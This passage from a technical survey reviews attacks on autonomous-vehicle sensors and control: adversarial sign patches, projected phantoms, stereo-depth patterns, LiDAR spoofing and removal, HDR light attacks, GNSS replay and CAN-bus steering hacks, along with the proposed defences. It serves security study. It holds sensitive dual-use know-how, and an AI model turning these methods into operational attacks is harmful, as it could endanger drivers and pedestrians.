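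P(hiding succeeds) = pⁿ

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, a hiding attack succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches, while an appearing attack succeeds in almost 100%. With p = 0.1, an appearing attack would still work about 65% of the time, while a hiding attack would practically never work.

Real video frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames show the sign at nearly the same size and angle and in the same light, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, the attack succeeds or fails at all ten moments together, and hiding and appearing both succeed 90% of the time. The rooftop results suggest strong dependence. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, and Car 2 could keep a stop sign in memory after detecting it for one second. Even with only ten independent moments per approach and p =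 0.9, the attack would have succeeded on three approaches in a row only about 4% of the time.

Wang's team therefore does not multiply over frames. They divide the range in which a model can detect the sign into k stretches of road and measure fᵢ, the average share of frames in which the attack succeeds in stretch i. If d is the length of the whole range, v the car's speed and τ the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign, the approach contains n = d/(vτ) opportunities to memorise it. Their two metrics are

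SysHA = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^(n/k)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(n/k)

where SysHA estimates how often a hiding attack succeeds against the whole system and SysAA does the same for an appearing attack. If every fᵢ equals p, they reduce to the two simpler formulas. Frames within one opportunity now count together, and an attack may be strong at 25 metres and weak at 10. The metrics still treat separate opportunities as independent, however, and the result depends heavily on τ. Over 30 metres at 30 mph with a success rate of 0.9 throughout, SysHA is about 79% if the car needs a full second to memorise the sign, but about 1% if it needs only a twentieth of a second. The tests had shown only that one second was enough, so the team averaged over values of τ in this range and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

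They then reprinted the attacks, filmed them outdoors and applied the metrics to research models. RP2 succeeded in 56.8% of frames against the model it was designed on, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres, and its SysHA was 6.6%. The *Seeing isn't Believing* hiding attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. When they transferred all three attacks to six other models, the average fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6%. The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* had seemed weaker than the hiding attack when measured by frames alone, but its SysAA was 87.6% against the model it was designed on and 64.2% in transfer.

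If the metrics are right, hiding attacks are easier to defend against than appearing attacks, because the defence needs to restore the real sign only once. But the team did not try appearing attacks on the cars, so its evidence that these attacks are easier to carry out comes from the formulas and the research models.

Memory also cannot fully explain the 28 failures. All six attacks failed on Car 1, which has no such memory for stop signs, while Car 2, which has it, was the only car on which any attack worked. The slow speed may have contributed, because a car at 5 mph gets six times as many chances to detect a sign as one at 30 mph. The same patterns might therefore work better at normal speeds, at least against cars with this memory.

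### False lane lines

Lane-keeping systems detect thin, bright lines on a dark surface, which an attacker can imitate with very little material. For *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security research group, placed small stickers on the road in a test area. Autopilot, Tesla's commercial driver-assistance system, identified the stickers as a lane line and steered the car towards the oncoming lane. The system required driver supervision, and an alert driver could have taken over.

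Stickers on a stop sign exploit a quirk of the model, whereas a false lane line may also look real to a person, and a model that follows it is doing what its developers trained it to do. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes this distinction for an experiment in which a projector cast false lane lines onto a test track for eight seconds, describing the lines as plausible features that exploit the model's intended function. Training a model to resist adversarial patterns would not necessarily help, because it would still have to follow genuine lines that look the same. A human driver who knows the road, or sees where the other cars are going, may ignore a stray line.

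### Projected phantoms

Unlike stickers, which remain as evidence, a projection disappears when the projector is off. *MobilBye* (2019) used a projector to show false traffic signs to a commercial Mobileye driver-assistance unit. The earlier sign attacks required knowledge of the target model and someone working at the sign. This attack needed only a picture of a sign, with no altered pattern, and the researchers proposed mounting the projector on a drone.

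*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a later, larger study of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, gave the attack its name. A phantom is a flat image of a sign or a pedestrian that appears briefly in the scene and that the system treats as a real object. A projected pedestrian, for example, has the right outline and clothing but no depth. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which applies a related illusion to face recognition, attributes the weakness to perception that fails to distinguish flat objects from solid ones.

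The images can be very brief. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarizing *Wired*'s coverage, reports that a phantom lasting 0.42 seconds was enough to trigger a reaction from a Tesla system, and one lasting 0.125 seconds was enough for a Mobileye system. At 20 frames per second, the shorter time is two or three frames. Reactions included stopping and reporting the wrong speed limit. The researchers also looked for the least noticeable places in a video to insert the phantom, so that a roadside screen could show it without drivers noticing. Like the appearing attack in the arithmetic above, a phantom can succeed without lasting the whole approach. The systems dated from 2020 or earlier, so these durations do not show how current ones would respond.

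A false sign can also reach the roadside inside someone else's poster. *bAdvertisement* (2022) considers an attacker who breaks into a computer network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it goes to print. Whoever puts up the poster then unknowingly completes the attack. The attacker may therefore not need to visit the scene, and the attack may not stay local, because one altered file could end up on many buses and billboards.

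*PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic images, which are distorted so that they look right from one viewpoint. Unlike EOT, which aims to work across many viewpoints, the attack targets the one where a mistake would do the most harm, close enough that the car has little time to recover. In the driving simulator CARLA, it succeeded every time in sunny and cloudy conditions at 7 to 8 metres, a distance a car covers in less than a second at 20 mph. *PHANTOM* argues that this kind of illusion withstands changes of light better than printed patterns do, but the attack's success rate fell to between 50% and 100% in the evening and at night, at distances of 4 to 7 metres. A simulator also does not reproduce how paint or paper looks on a real road.

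### Stripes that mislead stereo depth

Measuring depth might seem to solve the phantom problem, since a projection on a wall is as flat as the wall. Some vehicles, drones and robots measure it with two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, gives its distance:

Z = fb/δ

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, b the gap between the cameras and δ the disparity. To find δ, the software takes a small area of the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the best match.

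Regular stripes make the search ambiguous, because an area that matches one stripe also matches its neighbours. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this with a matching cost C. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, δ) ≈ C(x, δ + js)

for every whole number j, and the software has several equally good answers. Take cameras 0.3 metres apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If its surface repeats every 10 pixels, a disparity of 40 fits just as well and puts the object at 7.5 metres, while a disparity of 20 puts it at 15.

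In September 2026, a team led by Sara Rampazzi reported that simple visual patterns can make many stereo systems misjudge distance, whether they use conventional algorithms or learned models. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, and that an attacker could also make an obstacle seem further away, which would probably be more dangerous.

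The announcement does not say how large the errors were or how often they occurred, and the team will not present its paper until November, at the ACM CCS security conference. Until then, the claim about small patterns deserves some caution. *DepthVanish* found that simply repeating a pattern within a patch hardly worked. The model estimated the distance to one such patch as 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7, presumably because the stereo software used the patch's surroundings to resolve the ambiguity. The paper concluded that a small patch needs a more elaborate structure. The two findings may be compatible, since the Florida team chose where to place its pattern and tested other systems, but the published details are not enough to tell.

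Other groups have moved from simulation to physical tests. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested two patches, one optimised pixel by pixel and the other built from repeated blocks with gaps, by driving a ground robot with stereo cameras towards them from 10 metres away to 2 metres. The robot had no LiDAR, so the researchers had to judge the errors against an estimate of the true depth. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern that makes an object seem to merge with its background by giving it the same apparent depth.

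Rampazzi's team also developed countermeasures. For conventional algorithms, the team added a step that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from choosing a wrong match. For learned models, it changed the model itself instead of adding more striped examples to the training data. The team tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle but has not yet published figures for them either.

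### Deception outside the laboratory

Nearly all the evidence on scene attacks comes from researchers who fooled systems under controlled conditions. The weakness in stereo vision is partly an exception, because Rampazzi points out that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same errors without an attacker.

MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types* describes a similar accidental case, in which image-recognition software mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. Researchers at the firm Cognata identified the mistake. The photograph is good evidence that a detector can confuse a picture with a person in ordinary traffic, but it does not show that any car braked or swerved as a result.

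The most cited military case is less certain. Since 2023, press reports have included satellite images of Russian bombers parked at air bases with car tyres covering their wings. One explanation is that the tyres break up the aircraft's outline and confuse missiles or drones that compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target. The images are good evidence that the tyres were there, but they cannot show what the crews intended. The tyres may have had another purpose, such as protection against small drones. Showing that the method works would require a record of a weapon that missed because its software failed to recognise the aircraft, which the satellite images do not provide.

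## Interference with the sensor itself

Stickers and projections change what is in front of a sensor. An attacker can also leave the scene alone and corrupt the measurement. If s is the scene, h the process by which a sensor turns a scene into a reading, and z the reading, then

z = h(s) + a

Interference with the sensor adds an unwanted signal, such as a laser pulse or a radio wave, or changes how the sensor captures the scene, for instance through a scratch on the lens. An attack on the scene instead changes what is in front of the sensor. A person standing on the road may not notice interference with the sensor.

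Authenticating the data sent from the sensor to the computer doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help against a forged road sign, because the reading is already false when it leaves the sensor. Protection has to begin with the light or radio waves that reach the sensor. Designers of a LiDAR can mark the pulses it emits and reject echoes that lack the mark. Satellite operators can sign their broadcasts. Neither method works for a camera, because it collects whatever light is there.

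### Injected points and randomised timing

The oldest LiDAR attack in the survey by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, is a relay from 2015, which recorded the sensor's laser signal and sent it back from a metre away. Geometry limits what a relay can do. A pulse takes D/c seconds to reach a device at distance D, and the reply takes at least as long to return, so the LiDAR measures

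d ≥ c(2D/c)/2 = D

If an attacker fires a laser only after the LiDAR's pulse arrives, the false point can't appear closer to the sensor than the attacker is. To put a false obstacle right in front of a car, a roadside attacker has to fire before the pulse arrives, which requires knowing when the sensor will scan in that direction. Experiments in 2019 and 2020 did this against LiDARs with a fixed scan pattern, and the injected points deceived 3D object detectors. The 2020 attack worked from five metres away against a stationary sensor.

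Many recent LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses, so an attacker cannot predict the next pulse and choose where a false point will appear. Sato and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to synchronise with such sensors. Older models are still vulnerable. The group injected a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h by attacking a Velodyne VLP-32c, which scans in a fixed pattern. The wall had about 1,000 points on average when it was 20 to 30 metres away. Software can also look for injected points that contradict the rest of the point cloud, but only after the sensor has lost the true measurement.

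### High-frequency removal and pulse fingerprints

Hiding an object from a LiDAR takes less precision than faking one. In high-frequency removal, which Sato's group introduced in 2024, the attacker fires rapid laser pulses at the receiver. A LiDAR generally keeps only the strongest return in each direction, so it discards a pedestrian's echo in favor of one of the attacker's pulses and calculates a more or less random distance. The attacker's pulses can arrive at any time, so randomizing the LiDAR's pulse timing doesn't prevent the attack.

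Pulse fingerprinting works better. The LiDAR sends two pulses for each measurement, varies the interval between them, and accepts only echo pairs with the matching interval. In the 2024 experiments, high-frequency removal had a success rate of only 2.1% against fingerprinted LiDARs. Manufacturers introduced both fingerprinting and random timing to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

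Those few successes suggested how to defeat the fingerprint. Suppose the receiver tolerates an error of T_α in the interval, and the attacker's pulses arrive T_A apart. Sato and colleagues estimate that, in the ideal case, two of the attacker's pulses pass as a genuine pair with probability

P = min(1, T_α/T_A)

If the pulses come close enough together, some pair will always match. But a laser firing this fast overheats and weakens, so the false pulses no longer outshine the real echo. The group's adaptive version fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, and lets the laser cool the rest of the time. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the LiDAR is in its scan.

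Indoors, the adaptive attack removed all the points in a target area 20 degrees wide from one fingerprinted LiDAR, the Hesai AT128, and 96% from another, the XT32. The plain attack removed about 20% at most, but it defeated a third fingerprinted model, the Livox Mid-360, probably because that model's receiver tolerates larger errors.

### Results at 60 km/h

Earlier experiments on moving targets had not gone beyond 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues built a device that finds a LiDAR by its infrared light and keeps a laser aimed at it as the car approaches. On a private road, they placed the device at the roadside and had a pedestrian stand ten metres from it, just outside the lane. A human drove the car towards them at 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres away.

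The table gives the results at 60 km/h, where "Hidden" is the attack's success rate. The Livox Horizon is a recent LiDAR but not one of the fingerprinted models.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, plain attack: hidden | Horizon, no attack: detected | AT128, adaptive attack: hidden | AT128, no attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
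| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The often-quoted success rate of at least 96% up to the braking distance is for the plain attack on the Horizon. The adaptive attack seems to have added nothing at 20 to 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian 50% of the time with the attack and 51% without it. Its effect is much clearer beyond 40 metres, where it never failed at this speed.

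The greater distances matter because the car needs time to react. The paper's braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h leaves out reaction time, and a car at that speed covers almost 17 metres in a second. A system that took one second to respond would have to detect the pedestrian from about 37 metres away, where the adaptive attack still succeeded 87% of the time.

The group also ran closed-loop tests, in which the open-source driving software Autoware.ai controlled a small automated vehicle. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under the plain removal attack, at 5 km/h, it drove into the inflatable car. In the injection test, at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of an injected wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. Both tests used the older VLP-32c. None of the experiments combined a self-driving vehicle, road speed and a fingerprinted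 LiDAR, so the evidence for a high-speed crash comes from separate results. The roads were straight and flat, and the device could aim only sideways.

Before publishing, Sato and colleagues informed companies that use LiDARs for Level 3 and Level 4 driving. They recommend stronger randomisation and software that recognises the attack's characteristic noise, perhaps with slowing down as a first response. They say manufacturers haven't simply lengthened the fingerprint because twice as many pulses mean twice as much laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Spreading the same power over more pulses would shorten the LiDAR's range.

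### A fingerprint with two dimensions

A chip from October 2026 makes the fingerprint harder to match without adding pulses. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, randomise the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the interval between them. For each measurement k, the LiDAR chooses an interval Δt_k and an amplitude ratio r_k = A₁/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the strengths of the first and second pulse. The receiver accepts a pair of echoes with measured interval Δt̂ and ratio r̂ only if

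|Δt̂ − Δt_k| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r_k| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the tolerances. The absolute strength of an echo depends on how far away the object is and how well it reflects, but the ratio doesn't. Both pulses travel the same path within hundreds of nanoseconds, so if the object returns a fraction g of the light, the receiver measures gA₁/gA₂ = A₁/A₂. This works as long as the receiver responds linearly, and a very bright echo that saturates it would distort the ratio.

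The group tested the method with a pedestrian 40 metres away and the plain high-frequency attack. Without an attack, all measurements succeeded with or without the method. Under attack, none succeeded without the method, but 73% succeeded with it, which was enough to keep the pedestrian in the point cloud.

The result is encouraging, but the team has not yet shown the chip authenticating pulse pairs as they arrive. Instead, they scanned the scene twice, at two laser strengths, and applied the amplitude check to the recorded data afterwards. They tested only one attack, indoors, and it was not the adaptive attack that motivated the design. Because they compared the method with using no fingerprint at all, the test doesn't show how much the amplitude ratio adds to a fingerprint based on timing alone.

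Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that relays remain a problem. A relay sends back the LiDAR's own pulses, so it reproduces both the interval and the ratio, whatever they are. It cannot make an object appear closer than the relay itself, but a strong enough copy might replace the echo of a nearer pedestrian with a point further away.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla et al., 2025) describes low-cost attacks that need no laser, only a mirror to redirect the LiDAR's beam. The sensor calculates positions as if light travels out and back in a straight line, so it places whatever the redirected beam hits in the wrong spot. The pulses are the sensor's own, so checking their fingerprint would not reveal the attack.

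### Recovering a jammed point cloud

Rejecting a false pulse leaves a gap unless the receiver can also find the true one. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) try to recover the true pulse from the full waveform, which LiDARs normally throw away. The full waveform records how the light intensity changes over the whole listening period, before the LiDAR reports a distance, and it still contains the weaker echo from the real object.

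To separate the two, the method uses the fact that many LiDARs fire several beams at once and listen on several receivers. An attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR, so all the receivers record the same attack pulses. The real echoes differ, because each beam hits a different spot. For receiver j, the recorded waveform is

w_j = ℓ_j + f + n_j

where ℓ_j is the true echo, f the attack signal, which all the receivers share, and n_j noise. Subtracting the average of all the waveforms ought to remove f, but in simulations this recovered fewer than half the points, because it left some attack pulses behind and weakened the real echoes. A neural network, PULSAR-Net, which learned to label each part of the waveform as background, real echo or attack, recovered 83% to 90% when at least four beams fired together.

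The team trained the network only on simulated attacks, then tested it on a LiDAR it developed with a major manufacturer. With the best of three object detectors, the method recovered 92% of the vehicles the attack hid in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes, at up to 30.5 km/h. In the static scenes, detectors performed about as well on the reconstructed data as on unattacked data.

Yoshida and colleagues did not analyse false positives in driving scenes, so it is unclear how often the network would report an obstacle that isn't there. They suggest switching the network on only when a separate detector reports an attack. Manufacturers would also have to give access to the waveforms, which most LiDARs currently discard. The network processed about 32 scans a second, which is fast enough for driving, but it ran on a top-end desktop graphics card.

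### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

Cameras have trouble with scenes that contain both deep shadow and bright light. Many use temporal high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging, which takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them. The short exposure preserves detail in bright areas such as headlights, and the long one preserves detail in dark areas such as the verge. The method assumes that the lighting stays the same across all the exposures.

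Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, break this assumption with a flashing lamp. If X_b is what exposure b would normally record, the attacked exposure is X_b + Q_b, with

Q_b = E ∫ p(t) dt

Here E is the intensity of the lamp's light at the camera, p(t) is 1 while the lamp is on and 0 while it is off, and the integral runs over the exposure. Because the exposures differ in length and starting time, each collects a different amount of extra light, and the merging software has to combine inconsistent pictures. The attacker doesn't need to know how that software works or to synchronise the lamp exactly with the camera.

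The results varied greatly between cameras. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under a steady lamp of equal brightness. Several other cameras produced brighter images instead. The Wyze camera switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten attack trials, but in none of the trials with steady or irregularly flashing light.

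Comparing the attacked frames with a steadily lit scene makes the darkening look more dramatic than it was. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with a steady lamp and 9.0 under attack, so the typical attacked frame was only about a fifth darker than the unlit scene. A camera without HDR rarely showed the most extreme darkening, but it still lost at least half the brightness in 27% to 30% of frames, so flashing light evidently also disturbs cameras in ways that don't depend on HDR.

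The group also tested the comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked vehicle with the lamp three metres away. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. The display showed neither the green planned path nor the red blocked path that had appeared in the control trials. Domeke and colleagues don't claim to know which part of the software caused this, and because the vehicle was parked, the test couldn't show how the system would have steered.

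In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres and changed the image by less than 8% in daylight. A car at 50 km/h covers ten metres in about 0.7 seconds, so a roadside lamp would have little time to affect the car's camera. The attack looks more practical against a fixed security camera at night, or from a vehicle driving just ahead.

The proposed defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards the one that doesn't match the others. In a night-time test with three exposures, it found the corrupted one in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The typical error in brightness fell from 60% to 13%. The group ran this test on its own HDR software because manufacturers don't give access to theirs. Cameras that capture bright and dark areas simultaneously avoid the problem by design.

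### Lasers, heat and damaged lenses

Lasers can also create misleading patterns in a camera's image, and these attacks don't depend on HDR. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a real-time defence and notes that earlier versions of the attack were difficult to use in real time because they needed constant adjustment. Software that detects these attacks needs a very low false alarm rate because attacks are rare. At 20 frames per second, even a 1% false alarm rate per frame would produce one false alarm every five seconds on average.

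Thermal cameras, which some vehicles and drones use at night or in fog, have a similar weakness. heise online's *Study* reports that University of Florida researchers used heat sources to make such cameras show obstacles that weren't there, without touching the cameras.

Someone who can reach a camera's lens can alter every picture the camera takes. *Adversarial camera stickers*, discussed earlier in connection with the stop-sign dispute, used a mostly transparent film with faint dots to make a classifier mislabel objects. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a related attack using scratches, which spread light from the sun or a lamp across the image and mislead software that estimates distance from a single camera. The researchers designed the scratches on a public driving dataset and tested them on a physical camera. The estimated distance to a vehicle fell by up to 10.7%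 by day and rose by up to 16.9% at night, enough to make a car 30 metres away seem 35 metres away. When a light shone straight into the scratched lens at night, the software lost the vehicle completely, compared with a loss rate of 6.1% for a clean lens.

An attacker can scratch the camera lens of a parked car in a moment, and the scratch can pass for wear. Software could detect the scratch because it stays in the same place in the image while everything else moves as the car drives. If the scratch affects the image only when light strikes it from certain angles, however, a check at other times may miss it.

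### Sound, radio waves and radar

Many cameras contain a stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement with a small inertial sensor and shifts the lens or image to compensate. The sensor contains a tiny vibrating mass, and sound at the right pitch can shake it. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that never happened, which blurs the picture. *Poltergeist* (2021) showed that this blur can make detectors miss objects, mistake them for others or report objects that aren't there. Drones rely on inertial sensors for balance, and *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015) showed that sound alone can make one crash. Soundproof housings help, as does adding a second sensor that resonates at a different pitch.

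Radio waves can interfere with a sensor through its electronics instead of its lens, because wires and circuit boards act as unintended antennas. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, by Liao, Yan and colleagues, examines the threat of such electromagnetic injection to vehicle cameras. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) applied the idea to LiDARs, adding points, removing points and even switching a sensor off. A laser fingerprint may not protect against this, because the interference can affect the circuits behind the light detector. Shielding and filters are the usual remedy for unwanted radio signals in electronics.

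Radar, like LiDAR, detects echoes of its own signal, so an attacker can send it a false echo. A copy of the radar's chirp that arrives Δt seconds late makes an object appear cΔt/2 further away. Radar calculates distance from a difference in frequency, so an attacker who also shifts the copy's frequency can make the object appear closer, which a simple LiDAR relay cannot do. Designers can vary the chirps at random, as LiDAR makers vary their pulses, so that a false echo prepared in advance is less likely to match. Sato and colleagues argue that combining sensors generally improves robustness but is still far from a sufficient defence, citing known attacks on cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors.

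### Satellite positioning

Nearly all the attacks above took place in experiments, but interference with satellite positioning affects ordinary flights and voyages every day. The signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive extremely weak, so a modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

The International Air Transport Association reported in 2025 that incidents of aircraft losing the GPS signal had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency counted 733 cases of interference with aviation by late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. The analytics firm Windward estimated that interference affected about 970 ships a day in and around the Strait of Hormuz during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. In March 2025, the United Nations agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly called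 on governments to protect satellite navigation.

These figures measure disruption, not accidents, and they cannot be added together because they come from different methods. Much of the interference occurs near war zones, where armed forces' efforts to stop drones and missiles also affect civilian traffic. Crews can usually fall back on other instruments. Jamming is also easier to notice than spoofing, because the receiver stops reporting a position instead of showing a wrong one as if it were correct.

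From the arrival time of each signal, a receiver at position x calculates its distance to satellite i at position s_i as

ρ_i = |x − s_i| + cb

where b is the error of the receiver's own clock. With three coordinates and one clock error to find, the receiver needs at least four satellites. It also needs to know where the satellites are, which it learns from the navigation message they broadcast.

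The European system Galileo now authenticates that message. Its service, OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), became operational in July 2025. Galileo attaches a short code to each message, which it calculates from the message m and a secret key k_i:

tag = MAC(k_i, m)

The transmitter broadcasts the key about 30 seconds after the message and its authentication code. The receiver stores the message, waits for the key and recalculates the code. It confirms that the key is genuine by applying a one-way function H and checking that H(k_i) = k_{i−1}, the previous key. This chain of keys leads back to a first key that carries a digital signature. An attacker cannot calculate a valid code in time, because the key is still secret when the message goes out. The receiver's clock has to be roughly right, since anyone can forge an old message once its key is public.

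OSNMA thus stops an attacker from inventing satellite orbits or clock data. It doesn't prevent jamming, because a receiver that picks up no signal has nothing to authenticate. Nor does it prevent replay. If an attacker records the signals with an antenna at position q and rebroadcasts them with a total delay δ, the receiver measures

ρ_i = |q − s_i| + c(b + δ)

for every satellite. It attributes the delay to its own clock and concludes that it is at q. All the codes are valid. An attacker who can separate the satellites' signals and delay each by a different amount has even more control over the false position.

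OSNMA authenticates the origin and integrity of the message, but not the arrival times from which the receiver calculates its position. A delay of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres, while OSNMA checks a message's age only on a scale of tens of seconds. A receiver with an accurate clock could detect a longer delay, and one with several antennas could detect that all the signals come from the same direction.

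A car can also locate itself without satellites by comparing successive LiDAR scans, but LiDAR spoofing threatens this method too. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected false points that shifted the estimated position even in cities and indoors, where the many walls and corners normally keep the estimate stable and earlier attacks had mostly failed. The false points form a shape that the software matches wrongly in a consistent direction, and they move between scans so that the errors add up. An error of 0.29 metres may be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. Injecting a chosen shape probably requires a predictable scan, so LiDARs with random timing should be harder to attack this way.

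The same group's defence compares the LiDAR position estimate with data from inertial sensors and wheel rotation, which laser light cannot affect. When direction or speed disagrees too much, the system discards the LiDAR estimate, continues on inertial readings alone and restarts LiDAR positioning after the attack. Nagata and colleagues report that it detected position errors from spoofing with over 90% accuracy. The defence needs no extra hardware, but inertial errors grow with time, so it handles a short roadside attack better than a long one.

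## Code and data injected between the sensor and the actuators

A sensor reading passes through several programs and at least one network before the car brakes or steers. An attacker who can write to that path doesn't need to deceive a camera. Most of the weaknesses along it are ordinary software flaws that predate learned perception, but automation has made them more dangerous. A car that can steer itself needs a motor that turns the wheel when a computer sends a message, and a false message has the same effect if the motor's controller can't distinguish it from a real one.

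### Steering by network message

The computers in a car, called electronic control units, usually communicate over a Controller Area Network (CAN). Each unit broadcasts short messages to all the others on its network. An identifier shows what kind of data a message contains, but the CAN standard does not provide for naming or authenticating the sender, so any unit can impersonate another.

Karl Koscher helped lead the first comprehensive experimental study of a modern car's security, according to Foster and Koscher's *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (2015). The 2010 study showed that someone connected to the car's network could override the computers that control the engine and brakes, and could apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. Critics replied that anyone with that much access could cut the brake lines instead.

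The same group responded in 2011 with attacks that needed no direct access to the car. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues got into a mass-produced saloon through a mechanic's diagnostic equipment, a modified song file, the Bluetooth system and a call to the car's cellular modem. The media player shared a network with other units, so an attacker who used the song file to control the player could go on to control the rest. Steering and the parking brake were then among the last functions outside computer control, although some cars already had semi-automatic parking.

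In *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units*, Valasek and Miller (2014) chose a 2010 Toyota Prius and a 2010 Ford Escape because both had parking assistance, which lets a computer turn the steering wheel. They connected their own equipment to each car's network and sent false messages.

| Car and function | What false messages could do | What still limited the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, parking assistance | Turn the wheel to any position | The steering unit ignored the messages above about 5 mph |
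| Toyota, parking assistance | Jerk the wheel round at any speed | Little, because the restrictions on gear and speed relied on other messages that the researchers could forge |
| Toyota, lane keeping | Turn the wheel slightly at any speed | The car ignored requests for more than about 5 degrees |
| Toyota, collision avoidance | Stop the car even with the accelerator fully pressed | No speed limit reported |

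The two Toyota steering functions show that a limit on steering requests should not depend on other messages from an unprotected network. The restriction on parking assistance failed because it relied on data from the same network, while the lane-keeping limit held because it applied to the request itself.

Five degrees can still be dangerous at speed. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and 2.7 metres between the axles, the front wheels turn by a third of a degree and the car follows a circle with a radius R of about 460 metres. Ignoring tyre slip, its sideways movement after t seconds at speed v is roughly

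y = (vt)²/2R

At 100 km/h, this is more than three metres in two seconds, nearly the width of a lane. A driver holding the wheel could resist, but would have little time to work out what was happening.

These tests again required a connection inside the car. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, needed no such connection to take control of some functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They could disable the brakes at low speed, but Schneier (2015), in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*, quotes a journalist's account that they could take over the steering only in reverse. A year later they steered the same Jeep at high speed, but this time through its diagnostic port. Sophos reported that they sent messages posing as the parking-assist module and had to bypass a check that shut systems down when messages contradicted each other.

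### Steering through the driving computer

Later cars had better protection against forged commands. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the source of the false lane lines described earlier, also covers an attack on a Tesla Model S through its driving computer, which processes the camera images and issues the steering commands. Each command carried a counter, a timestamp and a checksum. The car also had a second, redundant network, and a separate chip controlled what passed from the driving computer to the steering.

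Forged commands from outside the responsible program therefore failed. The researchers, who had already gained full control of the driving computer, changed the program that completed each command so that it inserted their steering angle into a message with a genuine counter and timestamp. They could then steer the car with a wireless gamepad connected through a phone.

The attack worked without restriction when the car was parked or when adaptive cruise control was on, even at high speed. When the driver had just shifted from reverse to drive, the car seemed to treat the manoeuvre as parking, and the researchers could steer it at around 8 km/h. Using false lane lines did not require breaking into the car's systems, but it gave the researchers much less control.

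### Fixes and later cases

Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the 2015 attack (Fowler, 2016, *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*). Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad attack with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the group reported its work. Tesla also said it knew of no customers affected by any of the research. The group had tested software from 2018, so the 2017 update probably had not closed every way in.

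These repairs fixed particular vulnerabilities without changing CAN itself. In 2023, the engineer Ken Tindell described how thieves had reached a Toyota's network through the wiring of a headlight and sent messages that unlocked the car. In April 2025, the security firm PCAutomotive reported remotely controlling several functions of a 2020 Nissan Leaf, including the steering wheel while the car was moving. Many cars on the road also predate the relatively mature defences that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe.

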